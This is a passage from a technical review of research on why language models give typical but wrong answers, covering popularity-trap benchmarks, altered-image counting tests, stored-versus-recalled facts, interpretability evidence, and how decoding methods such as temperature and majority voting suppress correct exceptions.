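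Within each society, the models' ratings varied more between scenarios than the survey ratings did, so the models were not simply avoiding extreme numbers. When the researchers named no society, the models' ratings closely resembled their estimates for the United States. But the models were not pulling every society toward this American default. That would have brought the average of their estimates for other societies close to their American estimates, and the two were not especially close.

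The estimates were still less compressed than they should be under the statistical formula. The correlation between GPT-5's estimates and the survey averages across societies was only 0.27. With a correlation that low, the most accurate estimates would vary about 27% as much as the true values, but GPT-5's varied 49% as much. Multiplying 0.27 by 0.49 shows roughly how unusual societies were rated: if a society was one point above the average on the survey, GPT-5 put it only about 0.13 points above. GPT-5 made the societies too similar, but much of this loss came from confusing which ones were more permissive.

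Eriksson and colleagues say their results cannot show whether the models lacked information about particular societies or failed to use it. Asking in local languages removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, but in two of the four models the extra variation did not match the real differences any better. None of the models reproduced the difference that surveys found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in either English or Arabic.

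A bias toward middle values can also appear when a model has nothing to recall. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), GPT-5 and two other models scored clinical drawings from 0 to 5 and gave too few scores at either end. The models were given the drawings, so this is a bias in rating, not in factual memory.

In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) asked models for statistics about US counties, a task closer to ordinary factual questions. Llama 3 8B often gave the exact population of large counties, but its answers for other statistics clustered around a few values. The model was not simply giving every county in a state the same value, and Buckmann and colleagues did not test whether the values were close to a national or regional average.

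None of these studies directly tests whether current models shrink factual estimates about individual cases in proportion to how little they know. Researchers could test this directly by asking models for the populations of similarly sized towns in the same region, some much more widely documented than others. If models shrink their estimates this way, their estimates for the less documented towns should be closer to the regional average.

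## Tests in which the typical answer is wrong

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a dog in a photograph has may have counted them or relied on what it learned about dogs in training. Researchers can tell which it did only by using a photograph of a dog with some other number of legs. Several groups have built tests on this principle, but they disagree about whether the typical answer is the most famous option, the one that usually goes with the subject of the question, or the one with the most common wording.

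### Famous wrong options

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* introduced PopMCQ, a set of 12,210 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular every answer was. They made several versions of each question, keeping the right answer and changing the three wrong ones. In the "popular trap", all three wrong options are more popular than the right answer, and in the "reverse control" all three are less popular. The baseline uses wrong options picked at random.

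The paper's headline figures suggest a very strong bias toward popular options, but they largely follow from the test's design. In the trap, DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a correlation of −0.89 between being right and the popularity of the option it chose. The right answer in the trap is always the least popular of the four, so random guessing would also produce a strongly negative correlation. The paper also reports that, on questions the models had answered correctly without any options, 99.8% of trap errors went to an option more popular than the truth. But every wrong option in the trap is more popular than the right one. DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose popular options 66% of the time in the trap, but its error rate there (68.9%) was almost the same as on the baseline questions (68.8%).

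Accuracy is more informative. The question and the right answer are the same in the trap and the reverse control, so if models favor famous options, they should be less accurate in the trap. The table gives accuracy in percent. The average covers all four collections of questions in PopMCQ, and the other rows cover 874 questions that take more than one step to answer.

| Model | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse control |
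|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 open models | 42.5 | 43.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |

The open models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) did no worse in the trap on average, while the two stronger models lost about nine points.

The design may understate the effect. A very famous wrong option can be easy to rule out if it has little to do with the question, and the researchers say this is why some models did better in the trap than in the baseline. They also used a question's baseline version as the reverse control when it had too few unpopular wrong answers, which weakens the comparison. But GPT-4o rated popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible than unpopular ones, so plausibility may explain part of the nine-point loss.

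The researchers argue that many trap errors do not come from ignorance, since 29% of them were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse control. But 27% of trap errors were on questions that it got right in the baseline, where the options were random. Almost any change of options seems to alter many answers. Since average accuracy hardly moved, many answers must also have changed from wrong to right.

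A version of the test with "None of the above" as the right answer measures the pull toward popular answers more directly. The three wrong options were the most popular candidate and two of the least popular. Models showed a modest preference for the popular candidate, choosing it 34% of the time and "None of the above" 11% of the time, which leaves an average of 27.5% for each unpopular candidate.

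### Similar scientists and everyday constraints

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models favor answers that are strongly associated with something in the question. Their benchmark, TrapQA, includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. Most of the description fits both men, but the lack of a Nobel Prize rules out Einstein.

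Hu and colleagues also asked two yes-or-no questions in separate conversations, in this case whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. The table shows percentage error rates on the original questions, overall and for three subsets.

| Model and amount of reasoning | All questions | Both facts right when asked separately | Wrong candidate more famous | Wrong candidate not more famous |
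|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9 | 19.0 | 17.4 | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, none | 37.2 | 34.5 | 34.7 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6 | 6.0 | 8.9 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 13.5 |

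Gemini also wrote the questions, which may have helped it.

The models could produce the relevant facts for many of the questions they got wrong. When asked for each fact separately, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning gave both correctly for 61% of the questions it got wrong. Some of those correct answers may be luck, because guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. But when Claude reasoned for longer, its error rate on questions where it had both facts right fell from 19.0% to 2.6%, so it had apparently been failing to use many of the facts it could produce. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, there were no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

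In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a pull toward famous names would produce. Models have probably learned more about famous scientists, which makes those scientists easier to rule out. GPT-5.2's errors in the high-reasoning setting fit this explanation. Among questions where it got exactly one of the two facts right, it chose the wrong scientist 46% of the time when the fact it missed was about the wrong candidate, and 32% of the time when it was about the right one.

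Hu and colleagues conclude that the pull comes from associations between a person and a particular award, university or role. This is plausible, but they had no access to the training text, so they could not measure how common those associations are in it. The errors could also arise more simply, if the model failed to use the decisive fact. It would then be choosing between two people who both fit the rest of the description, and would often be wrong even without a pull toward one of them.

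The other part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday situations in which a familiar association suggests the wrong action. For instance, someone might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. People usually walk short distances, but the car has to be there. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong action on 3.6% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning on 36.4%. Missing facts are unlikely to explain these errors, since the prompt states the constraint. However, a few of the intended answers are debatable, such as the one about whether to tell a busy lighting operator about a spare cable in person or by headset.

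Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such a shortcut wins. In simplified form,

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ frequency of the shortcut association / frequency of the correct one.

The proof assumes that the prompt favours neither candidate, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by one and the answer depends only on the prior. This assumption does not hold for TrapQA, where the prompts contain a fact that rules out one candidate and the models usually answer correctly. An extension lets the prompt raise or lower the weight of each association by up to a factor of b. The model is then certain to choose the shortcut only if the prior favours it by more than b² to 1, or 100 to 1 if b is 10. The theorem shows that a strong enough prior outweighs limited evidence, which already follows from Bayes' rule. It does not establish how strong the priors and the evidence are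 in real models.

### Likely and unlikely wording

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would do better when the right answer was a probable string of words, even in tasks with a fixed procedure and a single right answer. The prediction held for models of the time, which were better, for example, at reversing a list of words when the result was a likely sequence.

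McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran a stronger test in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, using a preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering. They asked it to decode messages in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The coded message determines every letter of the answer, so a model can decode it by applying the rule, without using a prior. Yet o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages and only 47% of the least probable. It also tended to write more reasoning for improbable answers.

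Task frequency affected o1 less than it affected earlier models. Earlier models were much worse at shifting letters by 12 places, which is rare online, than by 13, which is common. With probable messages, o1 did about equally well on both, but a gap reappeared with less probable messages. A gap also reappeared between sorting words into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i".

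These results fit shrinkage, but they come from models from 2023 and 2024. Shrinkage also predicts more than lower accuracy on improbable answers: the wrong answers should be more probable as text than the right ones. The accuracy figures do not show whether they were.

### Familiar objects with an unusual part

Altered pictures make the direction of errors easy to check, because researchers know the usual answer in advance. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to other familiar things. They asked five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the legs or stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. For animals with an extra leg, they were right 2.1% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the normal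 number of legs.

A model that missed one leg would also give the normal number, so some of these answers may not come from a prior. But Vo and colleagues found that removing the backgrounds raised average accuracy across seven kinds of picture from 17% to 38%, which suggests that recognising a familiar subject and setting prompts the usual answer. The prior can also come from the picture itself. In grids where the number of shapes per cell followed a pattern in all but one cell, 56% of the models' wrong counts for that cell matched the pattern.

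Newer models do better but have the same weakness. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones, below the open model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model chose the usual number. Each question had four options, so if the models' errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong ones, they would have chosen the usual number in about a third of them.

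Part of the problem is ordinary difficulty with counting. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. But difficulty with counting does not explain why models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases when the researchers had removed a part, such as a dog's fourth leg, and in only 22% to 36% of cases when they had added one. A prior would be expected to have more influence when a part is missing, because a missing leg leaves only a gap, whereas an extra tail is visible evidence against the prior.

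Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what they saw, because a sensible viewer might take a fifth leg for a flaw in the picture and answer about the real animal. This raised average accuracy by only 4.3 points. The main results come from models answering without extended reasoning, but turning it on in four of the models added only 3.8 points.

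The pull toward the prior is stronger for some subjects than for others. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered correctly on 93% of unaltered counting pictures but only 15% of altered ones, and nearly all its wrong answers on the altered ones followed the prior. On altered industrial pictures, it answered correctly 85% of the time. Its 32% on altered medical pictures is harder to interpret because it scored only 61% on the unaltered ones.

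Evidence on model size is mixed here too. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two families of open models gave the usual answer more often. In newer tests by Alzahrani and colleagues, larger models were less likely to do so in every open family except Gemma 3. Including examples of five-legged animals in the prompt did not help in Vo and colleagues' study, and some models responded that the examples might be wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a later benchmark with pictures such as a pink tiger and a one-legged dog, concluded that examples in the prompt can help.

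### Birds that cannot fly

Asking whether penguins can fly is a poor test of shrinkage, even though penguins are the standard exception to the true generalisation "birds fly". People often write that penguins cannot fly, so that is the typical answer for penguins. A model that treats the question as one about penguins, not birds in general, can get it right from the prior alone.

An obscure flightless bird can be a poor test of shrinkage, even though a model that knows only that it is a bird should answer that it flies. The Inaccessible Island rail, from the South Atlantic, is notable mainly as the smallest living flightless bird, so text that mentions it will often say that it cannot fly. Shrinkage should do more harm to exceptions that nobody remarks on, such as a minor painter's birth in Duluth.

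People tend to write about what is unusual and leave out what readers would assume, which is called reporting bias. For example, English text often mentions black sheep, though most sheep are white. Log loss fits a model's probabilities to the text rather than to the world, so the model's learned prior can overstate how common exceptions are.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 novelists who write in Swedish were born in Sweden and 50 in Finland. If texts about them mention the birthplace of 10% of the Swedish-born and 80% of the Finnish-born, those texts will contain 95 Swedish birthplaces and 40 Finnish ones. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would estimate that about 30% of the novelists were born in Finland, when the true share is 5%. If the texts were more than 19 times as likely to mention a Finnish birthplace as a Swedish one, "Finland" would become the typical answer, and the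 model would make its errors on novelists born in Sweden.

The size of this effect will vary by subject. A writer is more likely to mention the number of a dog's legs if there are three, yet the models in *CounterCount* most often gave the usual number when a part was missing. Photographs may correct for the bias, since they show four legs whether or not anyone would mention them, and children's books and encyclopedias state many such rules outright. Photographs don't show birthplaces in the same way, so anyone testing for shrinkage in biographical facts needs to estimate what is typical in text as well as in the population.

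### Fame, association or wording?

An early study, *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023), compared the influence of familiar claims and common wording on models' answers. The researchers gave models two statements and asked whether the second followed from the first. For example, we can conclude that George Bush is a politician from Texas if we know he was governor of Texas, but not if we know only that he lived there. They replaced the verb phrase in the first statement with a random one, so that the second almost never followed.

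LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly label one statement as implying another when they also labelled the second statement true on its own. They were 1.5 to 2.0 times as likely to make this error when the second statement's wording was more common than the first's. In each model, the first effect was at least as strong as the second. Favouring common wording has some basis, because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often implies a more general one, as "she sprinted" implies "she ran".

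Fame has the weakest support of the three notions of "typical". The best evidence for it is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in the popular trap, but open models did not, and a more famous wrong candidate made the questions about scientists easier. Common wording has some support, mostly from older models. The strongest evidence is for the answer that usually goes with the subject, as four legs go with a dog. This notion also fits the errors that Ni and colleagues observed, in which models named well-known cities as birthplaces but little-known people as film directors. Models seem to favor famous answers mainly where fame makes an answer more likely for that kind of question.

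The evidence for association is still indirect for facts recalled from training text. With altered pictures, researchers can state the usual answer beforehand and count how many errors match it. No test on facts about scientists or other famous people has yet done this using frequencies measured in the training data.

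## Evidence from inside models: missing facts or overridden facts

A model may answer that Lindqvist of Duluth was born in Sweden either because its parameters contain nothing about his birthplace or because they contain the right answer but the prior outweighs it. The user can't tell which from the answer alone.

Whether the fact is missing or overridden determines which remedies can work. If it is missing, rewording the question or weakening the prior will at best produce a different guess. The model would need more training text about Lindqvist, more capacity to store facts, or a way to look him up. If the fact is stored but overridden, developers can instead change how the model uses it.

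### Completing an article and answering a question

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguish encoding, where a fact is stored in the model's parameters, from recall, where the model can produce the fact when asked.

To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. One article said that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money "along with bassist", and the model had to supply the name Bobby Paterson. In a second version, a question replaced the unfinished sentence. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either version were right. To test recall, the researchers removed the article and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, and two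 reversed the fact by asking which band Paterson had helped to form. A fact counted as recalled only if the model passed all four.

They ran the recall test with and without "thinking", the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. The table shows results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and recalled directly | Encoded and recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
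|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% directly and 11–12% even with thinking. Most of their errors on Wikipedia facts therefore do not come from missing knowledge.

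Rare facts are also usually encoded but often not directly recalled. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

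Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma 3 family suggest that larger models recall a greater share of the facts they have encoded. The 1-billion-parameter model could not recall about 91% of its encoded facts, even with thinking, while the 27-billion-parameter model could not recall about 41%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better, because the share of facts that were encoded but not recalled rose with size. The larger model had more unrecalled facts mainly because it had encoded so many more.

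The four-question test is also stricter than most users need. Someone who asks where Lindqvist was born does not usually care whether the model can name a painter born in Duluth. GPT-5 failed the full test on about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but failed the two direct questions on only 17%. Much of the difference comes from the "reversal curse", in which models have difficulty with a fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. When the researchers offered four options to choose from, reversed questions were about as easy as direct ones or easier.

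### How strong does a stored fact have to be?

The encoding test gives the model extra evidence as well as a familiar text. With only the faint trace of a newspaper notice about Lindqvist, the model in the opening example still gave Sweden a probability of 73% and the United States 24%. If the prompt also contains the opening of an article that mentions his school in Minneapolis, and this favours the United States by 10 to 1, the probability of the United States rises to 76%, and the model will usually pass the test. Without the trace, the same opening would leave Sweden ahead by 58% to 39%.

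A fact can therefore count as encoded even if its trace is too weak to outweigh the prior unaided. Shrinkage predicts such weak traces for rare facts, which would make the gap between rare and common facts narrow in encoding and wide in recall. So "95% encoded" does not imply that 95% of facts are stored firmly.

A revealing opening could let a model guess an answer it had never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro reject answers that a reader could guess from the text. Gemma 3 1B's score of 14% suggests that the openings do not reveal the answers, although a stronger model would be better at guessing.

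This filter also makes the study less informative about shrinkage, because it probably removed many facts that fit a common pattern. The results therefore do not compare typical cases with exceptions. The graders recorded whether each answer was right, but not how typical the wrong answers were. A model that failed to recall Bobby Paterson may have named a famous Scottish bassist, another band member or someone who does not exist. The study shows that models often fail to give facts they have stored, but not that they give typical answers instead.

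Its facts are also relatively prominent, since even a little-viewed Wikipedia page is probably in the training text. A painter who appears only in one local newspaper is more likely to be missing altogether.

### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly, but no more than about 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. Rare facts gained most. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts improved by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

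None of the questions required several steps of reasoning, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. Thinking made the thinking-trained models more consistent, with nearly all eight responses right on more questions. This counts against one explanation Calderon and colleagues considered, that thinking simply makes answers more varied and so gives the model more chances to hit on the right one. In contrast, asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step made them more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to get nearly all of them right.

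Models may also work the answer out from other facts. A model might infer that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club because the band came from Manchester and the club often hosted new bands there. The researchers think the text generated during thinking more likely helps the model retrieve a fact it has stored, since thinking helped much less with unencoded facts. Their comparison does not settle this, because a model that has encoded a fact has probably also stored more related facts to reason from. In either case, the generated text adds context that can shift the model toward the right answer, as the article's opening does in the encoding test.

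### Correct working, wrong answer

In some tasks, a model can write out the right information and then give a more typical but wrong answer. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025), Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. The model correctly listed the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, but then gave the decoded word as "infield" instead of "infidel".

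The researchers tested the model on this cipher, on counting repeated letters, and on forming a word from the first letters of other words. The model did best when the answer was common. In counting, it was much more accurate on multiples of ten and got most other numbers wrong every time. The researchers tried adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, and separately fine-tuned the model on each task. None of the answers in the fine-tuning data appeared in the test, so if a test question showed a row of 43 letters, no fine-tuning example had 43 as its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

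| Task | Original model | With the instruction | Whole model fine-tuned | Best single layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11.5 | 49.2 | 37.5 | 72.3 |
| Cipher | 31.9 | 34.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| First letters | 12.8 | 46.3 | 97.5 | 99.9 |

The instruction is the clearer evidence that the prior was overriding an ability the model already had, because it contains no information about the answer and still raised accuracy about fourfold on two of the tasks. It barely helped with the cipher, so an instruction is not always enough to overcome the prior.

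Fine-tuning helped more, but it may have taught the model the tasks as well as weakening the prior. Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the gain came from weakening the prior, because fine-tuning improved accuracy far less on two tasks with no typical answer, such as multiplying three-digit numbers. But those tasks may just be harder to teach. The pattern of counting errors supports their argument better. After fine-tuning, the peaks at multiples of ten disappeared, and the model did worse on longer rows than on shorter ones, as one would expect if longer rows are harder to count.

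In all three tasks, the prompt contains everything the model needs, whereas a question about Lindqvist's birthplace does not contain the answer. These results show that a prior can override a computation, but they do not show that it overrides stored facts. The fine-tuning experiment by Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan is more relevant to stored facts, because it changed how well a model recalled facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

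### Recall and guessing inside the network

If recall and guessing use different parts of a network, the network's internal activity could show which one produced an answer. Saynova and colleagues developed a method called PRISM to collect clear examples of each from GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. Their examples of recall were correct answers that stayed the same across wordings, about well-known subjects whose names gave no obvious clues. For guesses based on clues, they used invented people, about whom no model could have stored anything, and kept the answers that a model gave consistently. They also collected unstable guesses and ordinary text that stated no fact.

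They then used causal tracing, which disrupts a model's internal representation of the subject's name, then restores the original activity one point at a time. If restoring a point brings back the answer's probability, that point matters for the answer. For recalled facts in GPT-2 XL, the important points were in the middle layers at the last token of the name, in the parts of the network that process each token separately. Guesses about invented people showed no such peak. Unstable guesses depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt.

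Blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt gave a similar contrast. It reduced the answer's probability by up to 80% for recalled facts and 40% for unstable guesses, but had little effect on the consistent guesses about invented people. This is surprising for guesses based on names. One likely reason is that the group also included answers prompted by the wording of the question, which do not depend on the name.

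When Saynova and colleagues mixed recalled facts with both kinds of guess in roughly equal numbers, the average looked like recall, even though two-thirds of the examples were guesses. They argue that earlier studies may have missed such guesses by treating every correct answer as recalled. They judged that 510 of GPT-2 XL's 1,209 correct answers on CounterFact, a widely used collection of factual prompts, probably relied on clues such as names.

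PRISM separates recall from guesses made without a stored fact. It does not include cases where a model has stored the exception but still gives the typical answer, because all its examples of recall are correct.

### Never retrieved, or retrieved and suppressed?

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked for facts that Llama 2 got right with one wording and wrong with another. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when asked for Barrow's professional field, it answered that this was not clear.

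Researchers followed the right answer through the network with the "logit lens", which converts the activity of a middle layer into word scores as if it were the final layer. The share of cases in which the right answer ranked first peaked at 78% across layers when the model answered correctly, and at 31% when it answered wrongly. In some failures, the right answer rose in the middle layers and later layers lowered its rank again, but in most it never ranked first.

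"Stored and outweighed" therefore covers two different failures. The model may retrieve the exception but favor another answer, or the question may not prompt it to retrieve the exception, so it gives another answer instead. Weakening the prior should help with the first failure. It would do less for the second, where the model may need a different wording or some thinking to retrieve the fact.

The 31% is only a rough guide to how common each failure is. The logit lens can miss information that is not yet in a form the final layer could read, and it missed the right answer in many cases where the model answered correctly. Jiang and colleagues also adapted their questions from CounterFact, so some of the "known" facts may have been lucky guesses based on a name. In a sample of about 200 errors, only just over half named a wrong person, place or thing. The rest were irrelevant text or, as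 with Barrow, expressions of uncertainty.

The timing of wrong outputs suggests a prior at work. When the lens was adjusted for each layer, right answers typically rose sharply at around the 20th of 32 layers. Wrong outputs were often already visible in the early layers, before the model had finished processing the question. An answer that appears so early is unlikely to depend on much specific information about the subject.

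### Layers and neurons that carry the prior

Zhang and colleagues looked for the prior directly inside Llama 3. They asked the model to guess a decoded word before showing it the coded one, to get its prior ranking of possible answers. They then gave it real cipher questions and used the logit lens to get a ranking at each layer. For most layers, the match with the prior ranking was statistically significant either on every question or on none. The other tasks gave similar results. Because each ranking covers many words, even a weak match can be significant. A match also does not show that a layer causes the error.

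Older work examined a simpler prior, the overall frequency of each word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the predictions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model were closer to the token frequencies in its training text when it was less certain of the next token. They also identified individual neurons in the last layer that move predictions toward or away from those frequencies. They measured a neuron's effect by fixing its activity at its average and observing how the predictions changed.

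The neuron examined most closely moved predictions toward the token frequencies by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Without it, the model gave common tokens even more probability than their frequency justified. The neuron also made correct predictions slightly less confident. Shrinkage toward token frequency can therefore make common tokens less likely, and removing this neuron to weaken the prior would worsen the bias toward them.

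Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the word-frequency direction from Llama 3's activity, the pattern that makes common words more likely and rare ones less likely. Accuracy was 19.8% on counting and 6.7% on first letters, far below what the simple instruction achieved. Shifting the activity along a direction that other researchers had found to control whether a model relies on its prompt or its stored knowledge gave 9.5% and 3.9%. The prior that turns "infidel" into "infield" is evidently more than a preference for frequent words that one adjustment can reduce.

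### How a rare fact escapes overshadowing

Researchers who control a model's training can track a fact as it goes from missing to recalled. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on random token sequences in which a common answer and a rare one shared most of their context. They measured overshadowing after each pass through the data. The models gave the common answer to nearly all the rare prompts early in training and to almost none by the end.

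They attribute the change to the training loss. At first, common examples account for most of the loss, so training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned these, rare examples account for much of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the errors on them. A released model may never reach this last stage for a fact it has seen only a few times.

To see what changed inside the network, Huang and colleagues reduced it to a "circuit", the connections that matter most for telling the rare prompt from the common one. As overshadowing declined, the circuit gained attention heads (units of a layer's attention mechanism) that attended strongly to the one token that distinguished the two prompts. Some of these heads dropped out when overshadowing increased. In one small model, a head in layer 5 passed on information from this token, and the rare answer overtook the common one at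 that layer. Overshadowing in these models thus seems to occur because they attend too little to the distinguishing token, much as the models on Zucchet and colleagues' plateau attended little to people's names.

The researchers also fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on invented facts and stopped training while it still gave a common answer to some rare prompts. In the case they illustrate, the model produced the rare answer after they deleted all connections except those that most favoured that answer over the common one. This suggests that the model had already stored the fact, but the researchers used the rare answer to choose which connections to keep. They report no success rate over many prompts.

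These experiments complicate the overshadowing law, in which larger models and more dominant common answers increase the error rate. Here, both made overshadowing start earlier but also end sooner. This is partly because Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so a more dominant common answer left fewer rare facts to learn. Whether a larger model appears to overshadow more or less may also depend on when researchers stop training.

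### What probes and interventions can establish

A probe is a small network that researchers train to read an answer from a model's internal activity. If it succeeds, the activity contains enough information to derive the answer, but the probe may have derived it instead of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that their probes were accurate when the training and test questions shared answers, but fell to 0% on answers they had not seen. The probes had learned to do the task for the answers in their training data, so their accuracy is little evidence of what the model itself had computed. The 0% doesn't show that the information was missing either, since fine-tuning worked well when the training and test answers were similarly separated.

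Interventions provide better evidence about causes. If restoring one layer's activity brings back the right answer, that activity can influence the answer. But disrupting a name or cutting connections puts the network in a state that normal use might never produce. A successful intervention also shows only one way to change an answer, and the model may have gotten it wrong for a different reason.

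Calderon and colleagues found much worse recall for rare facts, while Jiang and colleagues found at most a weak link between a subject's popularity and recall errors. The difference may arise because Jiang and colleagues selected only facts that the model got right with at least one wording, which excludes the obscure facts it gets wrong every time.

They also seem to disagree about wording, but they could both be right. Jiang and colleagues studied only facts for which the wording changed the answer. Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates for formal and natural wordings, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. If a new wording causes a model to lose some answers and gain about as many others, the overall rate stays about the same, even though the model has stored facts that it recalls with only one of the two wordings.

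## Comparisons of decoding methods and of models before and after preference tuning

A model can store an exception and still give it a lower probability than the typical answer. Whether the user sees the exception depends on decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, and on any later training that changed the probabilities. Most decoding methods favour likely answers, and preference tuning may do so too.

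### Sharpening

Suppose a model gives the typical answer a probability of 60% and the true exception 40%. Random sampling produces the exception four times in ten. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, never produces it. A majority vote among 25 random samples gives the typical answer about 85% of the time, because the exception must appear in at least 13 of them to be chosen. With 101 samples, the vote gives the typical answer about 98% of the time.

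Sharpening raises every probability to a power above one and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of three, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to about 0.77 and 0.23. Programmers usually control sharpening with a setting called temperature, which raises token probabilities to the power of one divided by the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 squares them before rescaling, and a value near zero amounts to greedy decoding.

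If the model is calibrated, the typical answer is right for 60 out of 100 questions of this kind, and the exception is right for the other 40. The table gives the expected number of right answers.

| Method | Typical cases right (of 60) | Exceptions right (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 42 | 12 | 54 |
| Power of three | 46 | 9 | 55 |
| Majority of 25 samples | 51 | 6 | 57 |
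| Greedy decoding | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derived an exact formula for this trade-off. If P is the chance of a right answer and k is the power, then

rate of change of P as k increases = P × (1 − P) × gap,

where the gap is the average log probability of right answers minus that of wrong ones. When the exception is true, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.6, or −0.41, so any increase in the power makes a right answer less likely. When the typical answer is true, the gap is +0.41. At a power of one, sharpening therefore helps each typical case exactly as much as it hurts each exception, and total accuracy rises only because typical cases are more numerous.

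Xiao and colleagues found that the best power varied across 20 maths problems. Using the best single power, two, for every problem gave accuracy 13 points lower than using the best power for each. Their method chooses a power for each question, using agreement among sampled answers as a proxy for correctness. For a question about an exception, agreement would favour a wrong answer, because most samples would give the typical one.

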